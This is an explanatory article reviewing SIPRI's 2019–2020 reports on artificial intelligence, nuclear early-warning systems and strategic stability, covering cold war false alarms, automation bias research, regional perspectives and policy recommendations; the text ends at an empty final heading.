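# SIPRI's 2019–2020 Reports on Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Early Warning and Strategic Stability

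## The SIPRI project and the problem of false nuclear alarms

Between May 2019 and June 2020, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published four reports on how artificial intelligence might change nuclear weapon systems and the risk of nuclear war. They deal mainly with machine learning, in which software finds statistical patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. A nuclear-armed state could use such software in its early-warning system, which consists of the satellites, radars and computers that detect a missile attack and report it to decision makers. It could also use the software elsewhere in its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and send orders to nuclear forces.

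SIPRI's researchers wanted to know how AI would affect strategic stability, by which they mean that countries are confident their adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent. That confidence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. A government that doubts its missiles would survive has a motive to adopt launch on warning, which means launching after its sensors detect an attack but before the attack lands. A false positive, a warning of an attack that is not happening, could then start a nuclear war. If the system instead fails to warn of a real attack, which is called a false negative, the country could be left without its deterrent.

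### The project

SIPRI, founded in 1966, studies conflict, armaments and arms control from open sources. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded the project with one of eight grants on emerging threats in nuclear security, and SIPRI researchers Vincent Boulanin and Lora Saalman led it. Their working hypothesis was that the effects of AI would differ from region to region, so SIPRI held regional workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing in September 2018 and Colombo in February 2019. A fourth workshop, in New York in May 2019, brought together participants from different regions. According to the EastWest Institute's *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies*, more than 25 experts from eleven countries, including India and Pakistan, took part.

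Three volumes of essays came out of the workshops. Volume I of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) collects the work of 14 experts from the Euro-Atlantic region, including Russia. Saalman (2019) edited Volume II, on East Asia, and Petr Topychkanov, a SIPRI specialist in nuclear arms control, edited Volume III, on South Asia. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, published by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues in June 2020, brings the findings together and adds recommendations for governments.

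The essays give their authors' views, and Boulanin warns readers of Volume I not to attribute them to SIPRI or Carnegie. Most of the essays began as workshop talks, and they rely on open sources about systems that governments keep secret. In *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, SIPRI's announcement of the final report, Boulanin said that people could still only speculate about who would adopt the new technology in their nuclear forces, when and how, because the states concerned had not been open about it.

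### How a warning becomes a decision

Warning of a missile attack comes first from infrared satellites, which detect the hot plume of a rising missile, and then from ground radars, which detect the missile itself later in its flight. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified US documents with commentary, reports that in the cold war satellites gave American planners 25 to 30 minutes of warning of a missile from Soviet territory, and the older radars about 15. They would have had three to seven minutes' warning of a missile from a submarine off the American coast. Computers pass the warning on automatically. A memorandum to President Carter describes it going at once to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Officers there judge whether the attack is real, a leader decides what to do, and orders go out to the missiles,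 submarines and bombers.

In chapter 5 of Volume I, John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research compares this chain to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and early warning, and the other is the response that follows a decision, including silo-based missiles that cannot be recalled after launch. Machines already do much of the work in both. The bar between the weights is assessment and decision, which people still carry out, as far as outsiders know.

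Borrie insists that detection and response be kept separate so that people can question a warning before acting on it. He takes the argument from three scholars of accidents and nuclear command, Charles Perrow, Scott Sagan and Paul Bracken. In a system this complex and tightly connected, a fault in one component can combine with a fault in another in ways that no designer foresaw. If detection fed straight into response, a sensor error would lead to a launch before anyone could catch it.

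Borrie finds it hard to imagine a government openly handing the launch decision to an algorithm in the near future. He worries instead that software may spread inward from both ends of the launch process until the people in the middle have neither the time nor the information to disagree with it. Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer, had already argued that missile crews who follow preset instructions in a bunker are themselves parts of an automated system. The Soviet Union went further in 1985 with a system that Western writers call Dead Hand. In Borrie's account, if sensors indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and communications with the leadership had failed, the officers on duty in a protected bunker received the authority to launch.

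Even this is uncertain. Three chapters later, Topychkanov describes what appears to be the same system under its Russian name, Perimetr. He says the system seeks a yes-or-no command from the General Staff, then from the president's nuclear briefcase, then from any command centre of the missile forces, and starts the retaliation itself if nobody answers. Two specialists in the same book disagree about whether a human makes the final decision to launch. Any claim about how machine learning would fit into these systems has to allow for this much uncertainty.

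### Three false alarms

Borrie uses three cold war incidents to show the role of people in the bar of the dumb-bell. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a war exercise tape onto a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), feeding a simulated nuclear attack into the live warning system. Operators discovered the error because they could check the radars separately. Borrie presents this as a success for dual phenomenology, the practice of checking a warning against a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. The Soviet system did not always have such a backup, which was expensive.

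According to the same account, NORAD telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980 to say that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell Carter, who would have had a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate, when a third caller said the alarm was false. Technicians eventually blamed a computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

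In the third case, in September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles when it would face massive retaliation, so he reported the alarm as false. The satellites had detected light reflected off clouds, which the software had classified as missile plumes.

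Declassified records complicate the two American stories. The National Security Archive places Brzezinski's calls on 9 November 1979, relying on the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places them in June 1980, as Borrie does. Neither date fits the reported missile numbers well. Screens showed 1,400 missiles in November 1979, according to another National Security Archive posting, while in June 1980 the faulty messages showed 2 and then 200, because a 2 had replaced some of the zeros in a routine report of "000" launches. The tape explanation is also doubtful. Test software reached the live display, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how it happened. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the chip had not failed again in tests.

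None of this weakens Borrie's argument, and the unexplained failures tend to support it. In June 1980, commanders were able to call off the alert after bomber crews had started their engines because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. The corrupted messages came from a computer downstream of these sensors.

In 1960, a radar in Greenland also produced a false report of a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon. Other false alerts came on 28 May and 6 June 1980. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* documents a call that Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, received about a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom argued against launching missiles rapidly on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not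 good enough".

Brown took a more reassuring view, telling Carter to expect more false alerts but promising that "human safeguards", the people reading the data, would prevent anything irretrievable. The National Security Archive reports Sagan's objection that these safeguards were tested under easy conditions. If a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

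### Two readings of 1983

Volume I contains two accounts of the Petrov incident, and they point to different safeguards. Borrie credits human judgement, especially the ability to think about context. The Soviet computer could not consider why an attack would involve only five missiles. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a similar account in chapter 9. The automated system reported a strike with its highest level of confidence, but Petrov trusted what he later called a funny feeling in his gut.

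Topychkanov gives Petrov a smaller role. The satellites were one of several sources of warning, and the others did not support the alarm. Petrov's job was to interpret the data on his screen and report to his superiors, and people well above him would decide whether to launch. Topychkanov still judges that the risk of a mistaken order was high, because he describes launch on warning as the main principle of Soviet nuclear posture, with almost no time for separate checks. Specialists disagree about that posture, and some think Moscow would have waited for actual explosions. His chapter is also not quite consistent, since the main text gives Petrov no chance to double-check the alarm, while a box on the same page describes him and his team comparing it with other intelligence and failing to establish whether it was real.

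The two readings can both be true, since Petrov could have made a good call without being the last barrier. But they differ on which safeguard a government should protect. If it was Petrov's scepticism, the danger is an officer who trusts the software too much. If it was the other sources and higher levels of command, the danger is a modernised system that merges those sources into one assessment before anyone senior sees them.

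### How much one alarm proves

Some arithmetic shows how much the other sources contribute. The numbers are an illustration and not SIPRI's. Suppose that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance on a given day, that a sensor catches 99% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a million days, which is about 2,700 years, one would expect a single attack and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm is therefore real about 0.1% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

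$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.000001}{0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.001 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.001$$

A second, equally good sensor whose errors are independent of the first's would give a false alarm on only about one of those 1,000 days when the first does. Both sensors would then give a false alarm together about once for each real attack they detect, so when both go off, the attack would be real about 50% of the time. But if the sensors share a weakness, and the second repeats one in ten of the first's false alarms, there would be 100 shared false alarms for each real attack, and the probability that the attack is real would fall to about 1%.

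So a second sensor protects against false alarms much better if it fails for different reasons than the first. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false detection by an infrared satellite but has no effect on radar. A fault in a computer that handles data from both can still cause a false alarm even when the sensors work correctly, which is roughly what happened at NORAD.

Machine learning could raise or lower these numbers. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, points out in chapter 7 of Volume I that learned algorithms may get better at telling missiles from aeroplanes and birds on radar, which would reduce false alarms. In the illustration, cutting one sensor's false alarms by a factor of ten raises the chance that an alarm is real from 0.1% to about 1%. Adding a second independent sensor would raise it much more. But a state could lose the independence between its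 sensors by running the same model over satellite and radar data, or by training two models on the same simulated attacks.

A machine-learning system for detecting nuclear missile attacks would have to train on simulated ones, since there are no recordings of a real strike. In chapter 4, Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency argues that machine learning has succeeded where data are abundant, that data are scarce for many military problems, and that simulated data can only be as good as the simulation. An adversary might also deliberately cause shared errors with deceptive inputs or corrupted training data.

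The one-in-a-million chance of attack applies to an ordinary day. In a grave crisis, an official might put the chance at one in 1,000, and a single alarm from the same unimproved sensor would then be real about half the time. This calculation illustrates Sagan's objection. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were easier to disbelieve because few people expected a war at the time.

### Automation bias

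Petrov rightly distrusted his equipment. Borrie wonders whether officers who have grown up with reliable smartphones and voice assistants would be as sceptical. Horowitz describes two ways a future incident could end badly. A state might automate early warning completely, leaving no officer to question a false alarm, though he thinks this unlikely. Or an officer in Petrov's position might believe the machine and report an attack.

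The second possibility is automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system and stop questioning it. In Horowitz's account, users grow so used to an algorithm being right that they miss errors an unbiased person would notice. He calls this outcome unlikely too, but thinks the research shows that the risk is real. SIPRI returned to the problem in June 2025 with *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. A summary of the paper warns that opaque recommendations from decision-support software can bias a decision maker towards acting.

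Automation bias depends a good deal on who is using the system and for what. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they already liked AI. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. The evidence for bias was much weaker where experts did tasks close to their own jobs. That is mildly reassuring about warning officers, who are trained and have every reason to care.

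Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) have since tested the matter in *What is Human in Judgment?*, comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed rounds, with ten or seven seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in training.

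The study measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could have checked the AI's advice by eye. Across all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on its advice 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9%. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% and 8.3%, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was well tested, while the public subsample switched at about the same rate either way.

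The cadets rejected correct recommendations from the AI in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the public (45.1%). In early warning, rejecting a correct alert would produce a false negative. As an example of people rejecting correct advice, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

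The result is evidence against the idea that military users inevitably defer to machines, but it is hard to apply to a missile-warning centre. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the study cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. More importantly, the advice was often wrong, so participants had reason to stay alert, whereas a warning officer would be working with a system that had been right on nearly every shift. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

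## Volumes II and III: how the risks look from East Asia and South Asia

The cold war alarms in Volume I were all false positives, but missed attacks get more attention in East Asia. In chapter 8 of Volume II, Saalman argues that American military analysts worry mostly about false positives, while Chinese analysts worry about false negatives. They doubt that China could detect a stealthy, fast and precise first strike, let alone counter it. Saalman made the same case in April 2018 in "Fear of false negatives", an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She also sees similar misgivings in Russia.

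Li Xiang, a Chinese contributor, explains in chapter 2 why Beijing feels exposed. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relies on a small force of mobile missiles that it moves and hides. The United States cannot be sure of destroying them all, and in Li's view this "first-strike uncertainty" makes China's deterrent credible. If AI helped the United States work out where the missiles deploy, which routes they take and where they launch from, the uncertainty would disappear.

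Li's best evidence is a 2017 study from the University of Missouri. Researchers trained a deep-learning model on 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites, and it found Chinese sites with about 90% accuracy in 42 minutes, a task that would have taken a person almost 60 hours. But Li acknowledges that the model did less well on camouflaged sites, and a fixed air-defence site is much easier to find than a hidden mobile launcher.

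### What the fear does to a warning system

A simple calculation, again an illustration and not SIPRI's, shows why it matters which error a government fears more. Let $C_F$ be the cost it assigns to launching on a false alarm, and $C_M$ the cost of failing to respond to a real attack. If $p$ is the probability that the attack is real, launching has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$ and waiting has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Launching looks better when

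$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

A government that thinks launching on a false alarm is as bad as missing a real attack would launch only if it put the chance of a real attack above 50%. If it thinks missing a real attack is ten times worse, the threshold falls to about 9%.

In the earlier example, a government with the 9% threshold would launch on an alarm from two independent sensors, because such an alarm is real about half the time. If the sensors shared a weakness, the chance that the alarm was real would fall to about 1%, and a government that knew about the weakness would wait. A government that wrongly believed its sensors were independent would still put the chance at about 50% and launch.

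The same fear affects how engineers set up the sensors. Suppose they make the single sensor from the earlier example more sensitive. It now catches 99.9% of attacks instead of 99%, but it gives a false alarm on one day in 100 instead of one in 1,000. On an ordinary day, the chance that an alarm is real then falls from 0.1% to 0.01%.

Saalman allows that better software could reduce both kinds of error at once. She writes that China might worry less about a surprise attack if it had a clearer picture of its surroundings and more confidence that it could retaliate. But she is concerned that the fear of false negatives will lead China to automate more of its command and control, and that the automation will then produce a false positive.

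Saalman's evidence for this is suggestive. She reviewed 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books and found that they concentrate on fault diagnosis, training, simulation and the processing of sensor data, none of which she considers destabilising in itself. The concept of "rapid response" appeared in China's 2015 military strategy but not in the 2019 version, though she still finds it in technical writing. She describes Chinese plans for automated launch on warning only as "allegations". She says that Chinese technical authors rarely discuss keeping a human in the loop, but her footnote cites a single conference paper, on data links for drones. The literature shows what Chinese engineers are studying, which may be quite different from what the missile forces use.

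### Alert levels and no first use

Li and Saalman describe two ways in which the fear could lead China to make its weapons quicker to launch. In Saalman's account, China automates its warning and response so that it does not miss an attack. In Li's account, China raises the alert level of its weapons because it can no longer count on hiding them. If that happens, he expects both sides to lean towards striking first.

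Their arguments bear on China's 1964 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, though neither of them mentions it. A country that will not strike first must either be able to absorb an attack and retaliate, or launch on warning. Launching on warning is compatible with the pledge if the warning is correct, but if it is a false alarm, the country has broken its pledge while believing that it was retaliating. The more China doubts that its missiles would survive an attack, the more its pledge depends on the accuracy of its sensors.

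Li says a fully automated command system could make accidental nuclear war more likely. He cites the Petrov incident to argue that people should keep ultimate control, even though their judgement is not always reliable. So at least one Chinese specialist makes the argument that Saalman found missing from the technical literature. Jiang Tianjiao, also from China, doubts that AI will transform strategy. In chapter 9 he writes that its military role has probably been exaggerated, that there are few real cases to study, and that people and their political intentions still decide wars. But he worries that AI-assisted surveillance will expose nuclear forces and that autonomous weapons could cause accidents.

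### Other views from East Asia

In her summary of the volume, Saalman reports that East Asian experts see an advantage in machines that decide by objective criteria, because they avoid human error and respond faster. Borrie takes almost the opposite position in Volume I, where he treats people as the protection against faulty machines. Saalman says the attraction is strongest for countries with weaker early-warning systems and smaller arsenals. That makes sense, since these countries have the least to fall back on if they miss an attack, but they are also the least able to check the software against other sensors.

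The Russian contributors are less hopeful about speed. According to Saalman's summary of chapter 11, Vadim Kozyulin thinks faster data analysis adds to "strategic time pressure", which pushes commanders to delegate more to machines. In chapter 7, Vasily Kashin describes a Russian early-warning system called Bylina that can operate autonomously under an operator's supervision. But he lists it under electronic warfare and air defence, so it offers little evidence of how Russia would detect a nuclear missile attack.

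Saalman reports that Nishida Michiru of Japan ranks military uses of AI from defensive to offensive and finds early warning more promising than uses in nuclear strike forces or in attacks on an enemy's command system. Nishida recognises that the same surveillance technology can serve both defensive and offensive purposes. For example, the United States could use a satellite network to confirm that China is not preparing to attack, but also to locate targets in China.

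The main question for South Korea is whether the United States could still protect it. Su Fei warns in chapter 6 that North Korea could use AI to find unknown flaws in American and South Korean computers and compromise nuclear command systems. She also describes a South Korean drone unit intended to watch North Korea's nuclear and missile sites. She thinks better surveillance could reduce miscalculation on the peninsula, but the unit could also weaken North Korea's deterrent. Hwang Ji-Hwan is more cautious about the technology, writing in chapter 5 that the South Korean military does not have enough data for machine learning, a problem Hagström raised about military AI in general.

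### Less than ten minutes

South Asian countries have much less time to check an alarm. Malinda Meegoda, a researcher in Sri Lanka, writes in chapter 9 of Volume III that ballistic missiles in the region have flight times of under 10 minutes, citing a 2018 article from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. American planners during the Cold War expected to have that little time only if a missile came from a submarine off the US coast.

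Detection, assessment and the leader's decision all have to fit into those ten minutes. A leader in Islamabad or New Delhi might not have time for a third telephone call like the one that told Brzezinski his alarm was false. Dual phenomenology also helps less, because the radar check comes later in the missile's flight.

Topychkanov adds in chapter 6 that the region's warning systems are immature. As of 2020, China was building early-warning satellites with Russian help, and India was beginning similar work. He expected some of these capabilities to take decades to develop. He sees a high risk of false alarms from new autonomous surveillance, early-warning and missile-defence systems, and fears that leaders so close to an adversary would believe a faulty report and use nuclear weapons pre-emptively. He gives no example of such an alarm in South Asia, so his judgement is a reasonable inference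 from the state of the technology and the short distances.

He also traces how a crisis might escalate from rivalry through limited strikes and conventional war to nuclear use. Once a conventional war had begun, the two sides would rely more on early warning, and their leaders would find a false alarm harder to dismiss because they would already be expecting the worst.

Pakistan's way of storing its weapons is a strong protection against a launch on a false alarm. In chapter 7, Saima Aman Sial of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad explains that the commanders who hold the missiles do not hold the warheads, which a central body called the Strategic Plans Division keeps at separate locations. With the warheads elsewhere, nobody can launch on a few minutes' warning. An alarm might still lead Pakistan to start bringing warheads and missiles together, which India could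 take for preparations to attack, but there would be more time to discover the mistake.

Sial expects this protection to weaken because Pakistan has decided to develop sea-based nuclear weapons, and a submarine has to carry the warhead and the missile together. She says this will shorten launch times and move Pakistan towards a ready-to-use arsenal.

### The Indian and Pakistani views

Sial thinks the danger comes mainly from India. She argues that Indian doctrine has shifted towards pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces, and cites India's missile defences, its longer-range cruise missiles and a March 2019 test in which it destroyed one of its own satellites. Pakistan protects its weapons by hiding and moving them, much as China does, and AI-assisted surveillance would make that harder. In her scenario, India destroys a Pakistani military satellite and sets off a crisis. Both countries then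 move from deterrence to readiness, which leaves less time to decide on a first strike.

Some of her evidence is weaker than she suggests. She takes India's launch of 104 satellites on one rocket as proof that it can put several warheads on one missile, but a satellite launch does not test whether warheads can survive re-entry and hit separate targets.

Kritika Roy, of the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, describes the danger in more general terms in chapter 3. India has to think about China as well as Pakistan, and she sees AI as another source of trouble in an already unstable region. Better detection could give a country false ideas about its adversary's capabilities and lead it to strike first. She also cites the Petrov incident as a warning against letting missile systems make decisions autonomously. But she thinks India's cautious procurement will delay the use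 of machine learning in its most critical systems for many years, and that such use would "probably need another revolution in AI".

Roy and Sial both think AI could improve early warning, but neither describes a working missile-warning system that uses it. Roy's Indian example, Himshakti, is an electronic warfare system that intercepts and jams signals. Sial describes an automated system in Pakistan's National Command Center, but it tracks the country's own strategic forces, not incoming missiles. Sial also insists that political leaders will keep the final decision to launch.

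Topychkanov observes in his introduction that Indian and Pakistani researchers generally avoid writing about possible nuclear use or security failures in their own countries, because others may accuse them of exposing vulnerabilities. That may be why Roy says so little about Indian false alarms and why Sial, who has visited the Strategic Plans Division several times, presents Pakistan's controls as so tight.

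Volume III was right that leaders would not hand over the launch decision any time soon, but its picture of slow adoption is now partly out of date. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, reports that AI does not yet run nuclear launch systems in the region but that India and Pakistan are rapidly building it into their conventional forces. Khan expects this to make weapons faster, shorten the time for decisions and make it easier to deny responsibility for an attack.

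Better information might even make a crisis worse. According to an event page from Harvard University's Belfer Center, a paper on India and Pakistan argues that AI-assisted surveillance can deepen suspicion until each side sees the other's restraint as preparation. This challenges Topychkanov's hope that AI-assisted satellite imagery would help China, India and Pakistan interpret one another's actions correctly.

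### Deceptive inputs and false images

An adversary could also cause errors with inputs crafted to fool a trained model (adversarial examples), corrupted training data (data poisoning) or false sensor signals (spoofing).

In Volume II, Liu Yangyue discusses adversarial attacks and data poisoning in a chapter on cyber-defence. Software that learns from past attacks can detect new ones, he writes, but attackers can poison the model or find ways around it, so a country should not place too much confidence in it. Adding machine learning can also give attackers more points of entry. Liu does not apply this to early warning, where it would matter at least as much, because a country that misses a missile attack may not get the chance to retrain its software, as a bank or a power company can after a successful intrusion.

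Volume III has even less on the subject. Roy mentions spoofing and data poisoning in one sentence, calling them a credible threat. None of the eight essays discusses adversarial examples.

Volume III pays more attention to deception aimed at people. In chapter 2, Maaike Verbruggen, then a doctoral researcher in Brussels, warns that AI could generate convincing satellite images of missile launchers under construction or on the move. The images could fool armed forces directly, or anger the public and create pressure for retaliation. Sial has a similar fear about deepfakes on social media. She cites the crisis that followed the attack on Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir, as a case in which manipulated information contributed to escalation. The attack took place on 14 February 2019, eleven days before SIPRI's workshop in Colombo began. A second sensor offers little protection against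 such fakes, because a radar that shows no missile in the air cannot show whether a photograph of a launcher is real.

### Safeguards outside the warning system

Borrie's chapter in Volume I discusses two safeguards within the warning system, a second sensor and a person between detection and response. Volumes II and III focus more on reducing the chance that a false alarm has serious consequences.

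Li mainly proposes that the weaker country make its weapons harder to destroy. China could use AI to plan missile routes around the passes of American satellites, make its submarines quieter and improve its decoys. In the earlier formula, this reduces the harm from missing an attack, so China could wait for better evidence. But Li's methods also include deception and interference. He recommends these against reconnaissance, not early warning, yet the same satellites and networks may serve both. The United States could therefore mistake an attempt to hide missiles for an attempt to blind it before an attack.

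He therefore also wants China and the United States to exchange information about what they are developing and to accept that each is vulnerable to the other. Kozyulin and Nishida likewise favour sharing information and setting rules for behaviour, because software with so many peaceful uses is hard to ban. Arie Koichi, from Japan, would include Japan and South Korea in the discussions because they depend on American protection.

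For South Asia, Meegoda proposes nuclear risk-reduction centres linking China, India and Pakistan, and an agreement on how to handle incidents at sea. He wants these measures to be legally binding because governments can more easily avoid carrying out political promises. He admits that border disputes could suddenly undo even the best of them. A direct line between governments could help after an ambiguous launch, but only if somebody answers it within minutes and the other side believes what they say.

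Yanitra Kumaraguru, a law lecturer at the University of Colombo, goes further in chapter 8 and calls for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Her definition of human control is also useful for early warning, although she does not write about it. The operator must have the necessary information, a clear picture of the situation and enough time to decide. Approving a machine's suggestion without understanding the context does not count. With a missile ten minutes away, an Indian or Pakistani officer could have the information and understand the situation but still not have enough time to decide.

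## The 2020 synthesis report and what states have done since

Time pressure is also central to the project's final report of June 2020. Boulanin and colleagues describe a paradox in which armed forces adopt AI to get better information and more time to decide, but AI also speeds up warfare, leaving commanders with less time and a reason to automate further.

The researchers surveyed the eight countries that acknowledge having nuclear weapons, which excludes Israel. All eight had made AI a priority. The United States had published by far the most detailed military plans, and China and Russia seemed to use them as a benchmark. France and the United Kingdom had only begun to work out how their armed forces would use AI. India and Pakistan had published less, and North Korea almost nothing.

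None of the eight governments had said much about AI in nuclear weapons, so Boulanin and colleagues inferred their views on nuclear launch partly from their statements about autonomous conventional weapons. Those statements were weak evidence, since the United States, for one, applies a stricter standard to nuclear weapons than to conventional ones.

### Benefits and risks

Boulanin and colleagues saw the most promise in early warning and in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and analysis of information about an adversary. Machine learning could help a drone recognise unusual troop movements by itself. It could also find connections in large amounts of intelligence and predict what an adversary's nuclear forces will do. They expected much less change in command and control, because simpler software already automates a good deal of it and engineers cannot fully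 predict how a trained model will behave on unfamiliar data. Experts generally agreed, although in 2019 two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, called on the United States to build its own Dead Hand.

According to the 2020 synthesis report, AI's effect on strategic stability depends on which country benefits. AI that helps a dominant country find its rival's missiles makes nuclear war more likely, while AI that helps the weaker country protect its missiles could make it less likely. A government may also react to capabilities its rival does not yet have by building more weapons, abandoning a no-first-use pledge, raising its alert level, automating retaliation or rushing into an AI race. A country that feels left behind might lower its safety standards to catch up, which could leave the governments most afraid of a first strike with the least reliable warning software.

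### How a failure could lead to nuclear war

The report distinguishes three routes to nuclear use. Accidental escalation follows from an unplanned action. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate action that an adversary unexpectedly treats as crossing a threshold. Deliberate escalation occurs when a government intends to intensify the conflict.

Workshop participants imagined the accidental route as a new Petrov incident, in which a machine-learning system wrongly reports an attack and leaders have minutes to respond. Some feared automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert already cross-check several systems before acting. Others doubted that every state would have the money or the will for such checks, and repeatedly mentioned North Korea.

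Even an officer who distrusts the machine may not understand the situation well enough to take over from it. Boulanin and colleagues blame this problem for two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which the US Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft. In a warning centre, an officer might be unable to tell whether an alert came from a fault, a cyberattack or a spoofed signal.

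One participant's example of inadvertent escalation begins near the Russian naval base at Murmansk, where sensors detect an unknown underwater object. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert, and the United States sees this and does the same. The object is a surveillance drone that belongs to a non-nuclear US ally, which has lost control of it and told nobody. The participants thought this unlikely, but it shows that better sensors can't always prevent escalation, since here every sensor works and each side is right about the other's alert level. Communication would help more than additional sensors.

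Fake videos are another possible cause. Someone could fabricate evidence that chemical weapons had killed American soldiers in Syria, or that the United States had put its nuclear forces on high alert. Boulanin and colleagues thought that intelligence agencies would eventually expose such fakes, and that few groups had the expertise to make and spread them. That expertise is no longer needed, since cheap consumer tools now make convincing fakes. Exposing a fake also takes time, which leaders may not have in a crisis.

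As for deliberate escalation, participants doubted that a government would strike first because an algorithm predicted an attack. Developers would have to train the algorithm on war games, which could build in their country's assumptions about its enemy. Participants found it more plausible that a country losing a conventional war, partly because of its opponent's AI, would turn to nuclear weapons.

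### Deception and corrupted data

Boulanin and colleagues warn that once a state uses machine learning to process ISR data, an opponent could poison the data to manipulate the state's warning system. Volumes II and III hardly connect deceptive inputs with early warning. Boulanin and colleagues also cite two experiments on image recognition. In one, changes too small for a person to see caused software to mislabel a picture. In the other, software identified objects with more than 99% confidence in images that looked meaningless to people.

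In an early-warning system, the first weakness could hide a missile and the second could make the system detect one that isn't there. But in both experiments the researchers edited digital images and did not use a missile sensor. An attacker would have to break into the computers that process the data or change what a satellite detects.

To defend against such attacks, Boulanin and colleagues mainly want governments to fund research on testing, cybersecurity for AI, making models' reasoning easier to understand and spotting fakes. Until reliable tests exist, they would keep machine learning out of the most critical nuclear systems, especially command and control. They say little about how an attacker might reach the training data, or how a state could check that nobody had tampered with it.

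### The recommendations

Boulanin and colleagues make four recommendations, which governments could carry out in sequence or at the same time. The assessments of each one in the last two columns of the table are not SIPRI's.

| Recommendation | Who should act | What it could prevent | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise awareness of the risks and agree on a common vocabulary | Officials, academics, companies and civil society | Governments adopting systems whose limits they do not understand | Errors in the systems they adopt anyway |
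| Build confidence by publishing AI strategies, military doctrines and limits on AI in nuclear forces | States, alone or by agreement | Overreaction to a rival's imagined capabilities | Faults, spoofing and poisoned data |
| Work together on AI safety and security, and on beneficial uses such as arms control | Nuclear-armed states | Failures that better testing would catch, and some cheating on treaties | Attacks that exploit weaknesses still unknown or unfixed |
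| Agree on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces | Nuclear-armed states, with other countries joining a ban on full automation | A launch that no person ordered, or one based on a single faulty sensor | A person misled by false information |

Joint research on security is awkward because a method for finding flaws in a model also helps an attacker. Rivals would probably share general testing methods but not information about their own warning systems. Arms control is an easier place to start. Boulanin and colleagues suggest using AI to help verify treaties and developing a system for underwater vehicles to identify themselves. Such a system might have prevented the confusion off Murmansk.

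The clearest of the proposed limits is a ban on fully automated nuclear command and control. Every workshop participant was uncomfortable with such automation. Inspectors would have to read the software's code to verify the ban, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them. Boulanin and colleagues accept that the ban might have no verification system, as the 1972 treaty on biological weapons has none.

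They also single out three safeguards against accidental use: thorough testing, more than one type of sensor with different recognition algorithms, and checks by trained operators. They suggest training the algorithms on different data sets, which would make it harder to poison them all and would reduce shared errors. But if one team built all the simulated attacks, the models could still make the same mistake, and tests based on those simulations would not reveal it.

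Taking Russian and US nuclear weapons off high alert would protect against the widest range of errors, because leaders would have more time to discover a false alarm, whether it came from a broken chip or a deliberate deception. This measure is not among the four recommendations. Boulanin and colleagues support it elsewhere in the report, along with no-first-use pledges, but thought both unrealistic in the political climate of 2020.

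### What governments have promised

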